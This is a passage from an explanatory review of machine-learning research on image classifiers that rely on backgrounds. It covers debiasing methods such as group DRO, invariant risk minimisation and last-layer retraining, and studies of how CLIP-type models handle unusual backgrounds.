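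One method combines a classifier that receives only the object with one that receives the whole image. On FungiTastic, this raised accuracy from 43.2 per cent for the whole-image classifier to 48.3 per cent. But combining two separately trained whole-image classifiers gave 48.5 per cent, so the gain may come from using two classifiers rather than from treating the object separately. The benefit of context is clearer on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes whose objects and backgrounds are closely linked. On a version with unusual backgrounds, combining two object classifiers gave 86.6 per cent, while combining an object classifier with a whole-image classifier gave 88.8 per cent. However, the software that found the objects in these pictures received the correct label as a search term, which it would not have in ordinary use.

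The strongest case against using backgrounds comes from Spawrious, a set of artificial images of dog breeds. Each breed has its own kind of background in the training images and a different one in the test images. The whole-image classifier was right 99.9 per cent of the time on held-out images that kept the training pairing, but only 43.2 per cent of the time on the test set. A classifier trained on crops of the dog scored 91.3 per cent on the same test. The dogs were plainly visible, so the whole-image classifier didn't need the background. Such a large fall is not typical, because few real datasets have a pairing this strict or a reversal this complete.

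Combining the two classifiers did not automatically protect against this. When Janouskova and colleagues chose the combination method by its accuracy on held-out pictures with the familiar pairing, it scored 43.0 per cent on the test set, no better than the whole-image classifier alone. The background was never wrong in those held-out pictures, so choosing by accuracy on them did not favour the object classifier. A fixed rule did much better on Spawrious, scoring 91.3 per cent. It accepts the object classifier's answer whenever that classifier's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise takes the more confident of the two answers. On FungiTastic, however, the rule scored only 44.7 per cent and lost most of the gain from combining the two classifiers.

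Using the background is therefore an error only when it outweighs an object clear enough to identify, as in the Spawrious pictures. Borji observes that people are good at using context when it helps and ignoring it when it confuses them. An ordinary classifier learns how much weight to give the background from data in which the background nearly always points to the right label. That weight may be about right for a mushroom guide, but a wildlife camera at a new site needs a classifier that can still identify animals in unfamiliar surroundings.

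## Which debiasing methods followed from the background findings?

Debiasing methods change how a classifier learns so that it relies less on a cue such as the background. In tests with birds pasted onto unusual backgrounds, the best methods reach more than 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 to 75 per cent for ordinary training. On photographs from unfamiliar camera-trap locations, however, two of the best-known methods did no better than carefully tuned ordinary training. Some methods were a direct response to the background studies, but others came from statistics, and researchers only later applied them to backgrounds.

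### Waterbirds and its four groups

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a standard test for debiasing methods. The paper cites the wolf-and-husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues to show that classifiers can rely on the background instead of the object. Waterbirds therefore builds on an early background study, but not on the camera-trap experiment, which the paper does not cite.

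The Waterbirds dataset contains images of birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto landscapes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95 per cent of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

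The two classes and two backgrounds combine into four groups:

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

(Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give all four sizes but swap the two kinds of bird. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, whose smallest group is the waterbirds on land.)

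A classifier that predicted "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95 per cent. But it would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group it classifies worst, would be 0 per cent.

Half the landbirds and half the waterbirds in the test set appear on water, and the rest on land, because 5 per cent of a small test set would be too few images to measure accuracy on the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their shares of the training set when they report average accuracy. The average therefore mostly reflects accuracy on birds whose backgrounds match their type, while worst-group accuracy measures performance on birds whose backgrounds don't match.

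### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over the training images. The loss on an image grows as the network's score for the correct label falls. Waterbirds on land make up so little of the training set that mistakes on them hardly affect the average.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead. If θ stands for the network's weights and L_g(θ) for the average loss in group g, the two objectives are

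- ordinary training: minimise over θ the average loss over all training images
- group DRO: minimise over θ the maximum over g of L_g(θ)

Other researchers had already proposed group DRO for training data whose classes or sources change in frequency. The background studies gave it a new use.

In practice, recomputing every group's loss after each small change to the network would take too long. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running importance q_g for each group and update it with every image:

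1. Pick a group g and an image from it, and compute the loss on that image.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a small fixed step size.
3. Divide all the q's by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on this image, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Suppose all four groups start with an importance of 0.25, the step size is 0.5, and the losses are 0.1 in three groups and 2.0 in the fourth. After one image from each group, the fourth group's importance rises to 0.46 and each of the others falls to 0.18. Images from the fourth group now change the network more than twice as much as the others do. As the fourth group's loss falls, its importance stops growing and another group's importance can catch up. An earlier version of the algorithm switched entirely to the group with the highest loss at each step, which made training unstable. Training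 time with the gradual update differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5 per cent.

### Why the worst-group objective needs strong regularisation

A large network can memorise all 4,795 training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Once the loss is close to zero on every image, the average loss and the highest group loss are both close to zero, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. But memorising those 56 images doesn't enable the network to recognise other waterbirds on land.

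Regularisation means limiting how closely a network can fit its training data. One way is to add a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ for Waterbirds from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0. Another way is to stop early, in this case after one pass through the data instead of 300. They trained a ResNet-50 that had already learned from ImageNet, with these results on the test set:

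| Regularisation | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Regularisation alone made ordinary training much worse for the rare groups. When a network can't fit every image, ordinary training lets the errors fall on the groups that count least in the average. With the strong penalty, ordinary training reached only 35.7 per cent accuracy on the worst group's training images, compared with 97.5 per cent for group DRO.

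In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with standard regularisation, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by almost 17 points over ordinary training, although both networks had fitted the training images perfectly. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the rarest group is blond men. Group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1 per cent on the worst group. Their conclusion that group DRO brings no improvement without strong regularisation is therefore true of CelebA but not of Waterbirds. Their advice to regularise strongly still holds, because group DRO gained more on Waterbirds with stronger regularisation.

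A network's accuracy drops more between training and testing on small groups than on large ones. With the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, an adjusted version of group DRO adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

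On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 63.7 per cent accuracy on the worst group and 97.0 per cent on average. After a wider search for good settings, group DRO reached 91.4 per cent on the worst group and 93.5 per cent on average. A much simpler method, showing the network equal numbers of images from each group, reached 88.0 per cent on the worst group. Balancing the groups therefore produced most of the gain, and group DRO's changing importance weights added about three points.

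Group DRO requires someone to know which cue is misleading and label it in every training image, though the labels can be somewhat inaccurate. In a test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent with the right labels and 37.8 per cent with ordinary training. They also chose their settings on a validation set with balanced backgrounds, which they admit is easier than what a practitioner would usually have.

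### Invariant risk minimisation: cows, camels and several environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) opens with a classifier that tells cows from camels by whether the landscape is green or beige, and so fails on cows on sandy beaches. The paper cites Beery and colleagues for the example, which makes this the clearest case of the background findings inspiring a method. The method's mathematics comes from research on cause and effect.

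Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs training data from several environments, such as different countries or cameras, and a record of which environment each image came from, but it does not need background labels. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, and that in one country 80 per cent of cows stand on grass and 80 per cent of camels stand on sand, while in another country both figures are 90 per cent. The probability that an animal on grass is a cow is then 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. The link between grass and cows is strong but varies, whereas an animal shaped like a cow is a cow in both countries. IRM looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments.

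Let Φ be the part of the network that turns an image into features, w the final classification step, and R_e the average loss in environment e. The objective is

- minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ R_e(w ∘ Φ)
- on condition that, in every environment e, no other final step would give a lower loss with the same features Φ

If Φ contains the background, the best final step differs between the two countries, because grass deserves a different weight in each. The condition therefore excludes such features. Checking it exactly would require finding the best final step for each environment every time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They let Φ produce the class scores directly, multiply these by a number w fixed at 1, and measure whether a small change in w would lower the loss:

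minimise over Φ: Σₑ [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)²]

The cows and camels example shows why IRM squares the slopes. A classifier that uses only the background, trained the ordinary way on equal amounts of data from both countries, would give "cow" a score of 0.85 on grass and 0.15 on sand. These scores are too confident for the first country and too cautious for the second. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the slopes are 0.087 and −0.087. They cancel when ordinary training adds the two losses together, so ordinary training does not discourage use of the background. IRM squares each slope before adding, so the two penalties add up. A rule based on the animal's shape can have a slope of zero in both countries and so avoid the penalty.

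The method would have no effect here with only one environment, since ordinary training already brings the slope to zero. Splitting one dataset at random into two halves doesn't help either, because grass would predict cows equally well in both. Arjovsky and colleagues criticise shuffling data before dividing it, since this destroys the information about which links vary between environments.

The correlation between background and label also has to differ between environments. If exactly 85 per cent of cows stood on grass in every country, the penalty would not detect a model's reliance on the background. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that their method finds the stable features for simple linear models, given enough varied environments, but the number required grows with the number of inputs. They could not prove a similar result for neural networks, although two environments were enough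 in their experiment with images.

Group DRO would not solve this version of the problem if its groups were the two countries. Whatever weights it gave them, grass would still predict "cow" 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It works on Waterbirds because its groups separate the birds by background, so weighting the groups equally removes the link between bird type and background.

The image experiment used coloured digits, and the task was to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The digit's colour, red or green, matched the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test environment. A classifier that used only the digit's shape could be at most 75 per cent accurate in any of the three.

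| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM removed most of the dependence on colour, but the cue was one of two colours in an artificial dataset, and neither experiment in the paper used photographs. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) later turned the cows and camels example into a test problem, citing Beery and colleagues and IRM as the basis for it. This problem doesn't use photographs either. Each "animal" is a list of numbers in which the background signal is 100 times as strong as the animal signal.

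### The tuning objection

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether debiasing methods such as IRM and group DRO help in realistic conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both co-written the IRM paper, so they had no obvious reason to want IRM to fail. They compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including IRM and group DRO, on seven datasets. One dataset was the camera-trap collection of Beery and colleagues, whom they cite on background shortcuts. In each test, they trained on all but one environment, such as a camera location, and tested on the one left out. The full comparison required training 45,900 networks.

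Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz objected mainly to how researchers chose settings such as λ, the strength of IRM's penalty. Researchers usually choose settings by accuracy on held-out images, but here they are not supposed to have images from the test environment. In many earlier papers, researchers did not explain how they chose their settings, so some may have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

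They therefore reported results for several rules for choosing settings. In the table, "fair" means they used held-out images from the training environments to choose the settings, and "test-based" means they used images from the hidden environment. Each figure is an average over the environments hidden in turn.

| Method | Camera traps, fair | Camera traps, test-based | Coloured digits, fair | Coloured digits, test-based |
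|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.2% | 52.7% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 47.9% | 50.9% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 47.0% | 53.1% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

With fair settings, the three methods performed practically equally on the camera-trap images. Across all seven datasets, ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent, IRM 66.0 and group DRO 65.5. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the rules.

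IRM had a large advantage on the coloured digits only when its settings were chosen using test data. In the two environments where colour usually agrees with the label, colour predicts the label better than shape does. Choosing settings by accuracy in those environments therefore favours a weak penalty, which lets the network keep using colour. Janouskova and colleagues later had the same difficulty when choosing how to combine two classifiers.

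Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strong results of ordinary training to careful tuning, data augmentation and a larger network than most earlier studies had used. They do not claim that the other methods can never help. Their result is also weak evidence about group DRO as Sagawa and colleagues used it on Waterbirds, because the groups in the comparison were whole environments rather than combinations of class and background. Reweighting those groups could not separate an animal from its usual background.

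### Replacing the backgrounds during training

A more direct approach is to break the link between object and background in the training images. Building on several earlier background studies, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on MIXED-RAND, the version of ImageNet-9 with backgrounds from random classes. On new MIXED-RAND images, this network was 17.3 points more accurate than one trained on the original images. It was 22.3 points more accurate on test images whose backgrounds always came from one particular wrong class (MIXED-NEXT).

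The debiased network was less accurate on ordinary photographs than the network trained on original images. It must have scored about 71 per cent on MIXED-RAND, compared with 53.58 per cent for the network trained on original images. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that contain the object, which include MIXED-RAND and the original images, so it can have scored no more than about 75 per cent on the original images. That is at least 11 points below the 85.95 per cent scored by the network trained on them.

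Part of this loss comes from giving up a useful cue, and part may come from training on imperfect cut-outs. Xiao and colleagues did not separate the two effects, but a comparison with a network trained on MIXED-SAME would help.

Training on random backgrounds requires the outline of every object, but no background labels. It reduces a network's reliance only on the background, so the network can still rely on misleading cues inside the outline, such as a texture.

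### Learning from a first network's mistakes

In *Just Train Twice* (2021), Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues wanted to avoid labelling the groups in the training set. Their main text cites none of the early studies of backgrounds, so the method's connection to those studies is through Waterbirds, one of the four datasets they tested it on.

The method uses the fact that a network which has not yet memorised its training data makes most of its mistakes on images that break the usual pattern. It has two stages:

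1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited time, and collect the training images that it still misclassifies.
2. Train a second network in which each of these images appears several times and every other image once.

On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5 per cent). Waterbirds on land made up 19.1 per cent of its mistakes but only 1.2 per cent of the training set. Repeating the misclassified images in training raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6 to 86.7 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 97.3 to 93.3 per cent.

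The method counteracts the background and also corrects an imbalance between the classes. Waterbirds on water appeared among the first network's mistakes 2.4 times as often as in the training set, and since they are a large group, they must have made up about half of all the mistakes. Their backgrounds were not misleading, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the network missed them because waterbirds are the rarer class. When the researchers removed these images from the set of mistakes, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7 per cent, so correcting the class imbalance contributed to the gain.

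When Liu and colleagues replaced each image the first network misclassified with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy was still 86 per cent, so the particular images hardly mattered. The first network is useful because its mistakes contain the right mixture of groups, which lets the method approximately balance the groups when they are unknown.

The method still needs some group labels to choose its settings, such as how long to train the first network and how often to repeat its mistakes. When the settings were chosen for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was 62.5 per cent, lower than the 72.6 per cent for ordinary training with settings chosen for the worst group. This limits the claim that the method works without group information. With 119 labelled validation images, a tenth of the usual number, it reached 86.9 per cent, and with half as many it reached 76.0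 per cent.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues start from the background findings, citing Beery and colleagues, Rosenfeld and colleagues, and the review by Geirhos and colleagues. They found that a network that has learned to recognise birds can still give the wrong answer because of the background.

If some features describe the bird and others the scenery, the weights in the last layer determine how much each counts. The method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the earlier layers and replaces only the last one:

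1. Train a network on the whole training set in the ordinary way.
2. Take a smaller set of held-out images with group labels, and select equally many from each group.
3. Compute the network's features for these images, and fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression.

A single graphics card can fit a logistic regression on features in minutes, even for a dataset the size of ImageNet. Because the selection discards many images, Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the selection and regression ten times and average the resulting weights. They also use a penalty that pushes the new layer's weights for most features toward zero.

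These are the results on Waterbirds for the methods that adjust the balance between groups:

| Method | Images that need group labels | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, with the method | Average, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 63.7% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Repeating a first network's mistakes | Validation | 72.6% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Retraining the last layer | Validation | 74.9% | 92.9% | 94.2% |

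The figures for ordinary training differ by 11 points because they come from papers with different settings. Gains are therefore most informative when measured against a baseline from the same paper. Even so, retraining the last layer performs about as well as group DRO, which requires many more group labels and updates the whole network.

The comparison also slightly favours last-layer retraining because it learns from the labelled validation images, while the other two methods use them only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such labels should train on them. Using held-out images also seems important, since they got worse results when they retrained the layer on images the network had already learned from.

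Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, proposed a related method at about the same time. It uses one part of the training data to learn the features and another to train the classification layer. The method was a response to group DRO's tendency to overfit small groups, and Nguyen reports results that compare well with both group DRO and repeating misclassified examples during training.

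### What the network had already learned

If a new last layer is enough to correct the errors, the earlier layers must already contain the information needed to recognise the bird. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50, 95 or 100 per cent of images, then tested each network on landscapes and on plain grey backgrounds.

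| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, landscapes | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained only on matching backgrounds misclassified most birds in the worst group when the landscape was misleading. On a plain grey background, it recognised birds about as well as the network trained on balanced backgrounds. It had therefore learned what the birds look like, even without seeing any on a mismatched background. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a class's raw score for a picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a misleading landscape outweighs the evidence for the bird rather than erasing it.

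All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so they may not have learned their bird features from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise, which the network had to classify. In training, the top digit always matched the label.

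These networks relied completely on the digit at the top and scored 0 per cent on the worst group when the halves disagreed. Yet a new classifier trained on their features could identify the bottom half with high accuracy when that half showed another digit or an item of clothing. When it showed a car or a truck, the information was harder to recover, unless a few training pictures had broken the link between the halves. A network can therefore fail to learn the intended features if the shortcut is both perfect and much simpler. Real datasets usually contain some exceptions, such as a cow on a beach.

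The result also extends to ImageNet-9. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to a mixture of original images and images with random backgrounds. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose, and accuracy on the original images fell only slightly. This is a better trade-off than Xiao and colleagues got by training the whole network on random backgrounds alone. However, the two experiments also differed in their training data, since the ResNet-50 had learned its features from all of ImageNet and its new last layer was also trained on original images.

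Retraining the last layer doesn't correct every bias. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, while people go by shape. When a picture combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, the ResNet-50 chose the class that matched the shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, but training a whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4 per cent. Changing the last layer's weights is evidently not enough for shape features, whereas the network seems to have already learned the features it needs to recognise a bird on a lake.

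Kirichenko and colleagues mention two later studies that support their view. Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary training produced features about as good as those from specialised methods such as group DRO. Qiu and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a balanced set by combining last-layer retraining with the idea of learning from mistakes, giving more weight to held-out images with a high loss.

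### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds contains one known shortcut, but ordinary photographs can contain several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to test how classifiers behave when there is more than one. Each picture combines a car, a background and a second object, each typical of either the city or the countryside. The network has to classify the car, but in training both the background and the second object usually match it, so the network can use either as a shortcut.

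Many debiasing methods reduced the network's dependence on one cue, either the background or the second object, but increased its dependence on the other. Suppose that each cue matches the car's label in 95 per cent of the pictures, independently of the other. Someone who knows only about the background can balance the groups so that it no longer predicts the label. The second object still predicts the label 95 per cent of the time, and using it now lowers the training loss by more than it did before.

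This weakens the results on Waterbirds as evidence that a classifier has learned to recognise the object. High worst-group accuracy shows only that the classifier no longer depends on the cue used to define the groups. Li and colleagues also found that many ImageNet networks had learned to associate a certain kind of watermark with cardboard boxes. This cue was unplanned, so nobody could have balanced the training data for it before noticing it.

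One debiasing method trains several versions of a classifier's last layer, each on images altered to disrupt a different shortcut, and combines their outputs. It reduced reliance on several shortcuts at once, but someone still has to list them in advance.

Camera traps provide some of the most realistic recent evidence. In the 2026 study by Inoshita and colleagues, the choice of pretrained network made a large difference in Wakayama, which fits the finding that good features with a simple final step can work well. Wakayama remained the hardest region under training methods designed for changes of location, but those methods may still have improved results there.

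Like last-layer retraining, the method that worked best for Jeon and colleagues kept most of what the network had already learned and prevented the common cases from dominating. But it corrected for rare species, not rare backgrounds, and Wakayama differs from the other Japanese regions in both species and scenery, so neither study tests background debiasing in isolation.

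## Do large vision-language models still depend on backgrounds?

The large vision-language models that researchers have tested do still depend on backgrounds. Models trained on pictures and captions from the web recognise many objects in unusual surroundings, but less reliably than in the usual ones. Models that answer questions in words also sometimes report an object that is absent because the image shows the scene where it usually appears.

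### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that each image's embedding would lie close to its own caption's embedding and far from those of other captions.

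To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel". CLIP picks the class whose text is most similar to the image:

predicted class = the class c with the largest cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and of "a photo of a c"

Suppose the embedding for "cow" is (1, 0) and the embedding for "camel" is (0, 1). A picture with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8 to "cow" and 0.6 to "camel", so the model classifies it as "cow". But the embedding represents the whole picture, including the surroundings. If putting sand behind the same cow changed the picture's embedding to (0.6, 0.8), the model would classify it as "camel".

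This use is called zero-shot because CLIP needs no labelled training images for the task. Zero-shot CLIP might depend less on backgrounds than a network trained on ImageNet, because it has had no chance to learn shortcuts from the ImageNet labels. Web pictures also show cows in more places than a single curated dataset does. In the 2021 paper, zero-shot CLIP was more robust than ImageNet models on altered versions of ImageNet. A classifier fitted to CLIP's features with 16 labelled images per class matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust.

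One worry was that the web collection already contained pictures like those in the altered test sets. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports the effect of removing the most similar pictures from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy fell most on sketches, which don't test the use of backgrounds. It fell there by 11 per cent of its former value, so similarity explains only a small part of CLIP's success on sketches.

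The Waterbirds dataset tests whether models depend on backgrounds by showing both waterbirds and landbirds on water and on land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3 per cent of waterbirds on water but 70.1 per cent on land. It recognised 99.1 per cent of landbirds on land and 90.5 per cent on water. CLIP had presumably learned the link between birds and habitats from the web.

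Zero-shot figures from different studies are hard to compare. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 72.9 per cent for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, while *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 44.9 per cent for the same model. The wording of the text labels may explain much of the difference.

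### Animals in common and uncommon places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that the tests on which CLIP did well targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They built CounterAnimal, a test for CLIP's own weaknesses, from photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife.

They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal, removed unclear ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. Then they ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 per cent between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. This left 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The CLIP model recognised 97.62 per cent of polar bears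 on snow but 70.91 per cent on grass, and 87.76 per cent of vultures against the sky but 41.84 per cent in trees.

Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group. In the table, B, L and bigG are model sizes from smallest to largest, and the number after the slash is the width of an image patch in pixels.

| Model | Training pairs | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 (used for selection) | LAION, 400 million | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 points |
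| B/16 | OpenAI, 400 million | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.52 points |
| B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 points |
| L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 points |
| L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 points |
| bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 points |

Larger models lost less accuracy. More training data did not reliably help, since the B/16 model trained on two billion LAION pairs lost more accuracy than the one trained on OpenAI's 400 million. At the same model size, training on DataComp, which is more carefully filtered, led to a smaller drop than training on LAION. *From What to How* (2025) also reports that larger CLIP versions were better at telling a class from misleading lookalikes.

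Models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal than CLIP models did, but this doesn't mean that they depend less on backgrounds in general, because Wang and colleagues chose the animals and backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly. A set chosen using an ImageNet model's errors would probably favour CLIP. Wang and colleagues say they intended this bias. The 30-point drop for the CLIP model used to choose the set is also likely to be too large, because some of its errors on the hard photographs will have been due to chance.

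Backgrounds may not be the only reason the hard photographs are hard. Rubinstein and colleagues cut the animals out, put them on plain grey and tested an L/14 CLIP model again. The gap between the two groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained without any natural background. An animal can look different in different surroundings. Ptarmigans, one of the birds in the dataset, are white in winter and brown in summer. The cut-outs also have defects, so the split between background and other causes is approximate.

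### What 194 models show about size and data

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public CLIP-type models in July 2026. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion weights and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

The evaluation used ImageNet to measure ordinary accuracy, CelebA to measure accuracy with one misleading cue (gender), and UrbanCars to measure accuracy with two (the background and a second object). UrbanCars has eight groups, one for each combination of car class, background and second object. Its text labels named kinds of car, such as "sedan" and "pickup", because "urban" and "country" would also have described the backgrounds.

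Sarridis and colleagues then compared rankings using Spearman's correlation. It is 1 if the two rankings match exactly, for example if the largest model is also the most accurate, the second largest is the second most accurate, and so on. It is around 0 if knowing one ranking doesn't help predict the other.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
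|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size predicted accuracy on ImageNet well, but not worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy only weakly, with a correlation of 0.27. Two models that scored 83.1 and 83.0 per cent on ImageNet reached 86.4 and 31.2 per cent on the worst group of UrbanCars, where guessing between the two types of car would give 50 per cent.

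Despite the near-zero correlation for size, larger models were still more accurate when only the background conflicted with the car, with a correlation of 0.49. This fits the finding of Wang and colleagues that larger models handle unusual backgrounds better. The correlation was 0.25 when only the second object conflicted and 0.16 when both did, so extra size seems to help less against a conflicting object beside the car, such as a cow or a traffic light.

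Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Across 26 comparisons, the larger model was on average 2.63 points more accurate on ImageNet but 4.22 points less accurate on the worst group of UrbanCars. That average loss comes from nine comparisons involving SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two Google model families trained on the same dataset, in which the larger model lost about 15 points on average. In the other 17, the larger model gained about 1.5 points on average. One unusual model can affect several comparisons, because each model is paired with every other size in its family. A family with four sizes, for example, gives six pairs.

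The evidence that curation, meaning the selection of better training pairs, helps is weaker than the headline result implies. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection, averaged 78.7 per cent on the worst group of UrbanCars, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the study counts as unfiltered, averaged 54.1 per cent. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this 25-point gap to curation alone, but the models also differ in architecture and training. Models trained on DFN-2B, another curated collection of about the same size, averaged 62.8 per cent, hardly more than the 62.2 per cent for those trained on the loosely filtered LAION-2B. Models trained on DataComp-1B and on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0 per cent. On CelebA, though, the DataComp-1B models were 28 points ahead of the CommonPool-1B models, so curation can matter a lot for some cues.

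A correlation across public models shows which properties occur together in existing models. This helps someone choosing among them, and is a good reason not to choose by size or ImageNet accuracy alone. But nobody assigned the training sets to the models at random. Newer models often combine more data, smaller patches and better training methods, so a correlation of 0.41 doesn't show that adding data to a given model would help it. The 194 models also aren't independent, because many share a design or a training set. The weakest models strengthen the correlation with data. Those trained on 13 million pairs classified only 3.8 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, so their poor results on UrbanCars show mainly that they could hardly recognise anything.

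Worst-group accuracy has another weakness with text labels. If a model tends to choose "pickup" over "sedan" in every picture, its accuracy will be low for one group even if the background has no effect. With a different set of 80 wordings, the correlation between model size and the UrbanCars result rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

### Separating the object from the background in the embedding

Retraining the last layer works on Waterbirds only if some of the labelled birds appear on the wrong background. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, describe a method for the case where none do. It relies on an approximate regularity in the embeddings:

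embedding of the scene ≈ object part + background part

Suppose a duck contributes (2, 0) to an image's embedding, a sparrow (−2, 0), a lake (1, 3) and a forest (1, −3). The duck's embedding is then (3, 3) on the lake and (3, −3) in the forest, with an average of (3, 0). The sparrow's embeddings are (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), with an average of (−1, 0). Averaging removes the second number, which separated lake from forest, and keeps the difference between the birds. The average of the two backgrounds, (1, 0), remains in both results, so a classifier can't use it to tell the birds apart.

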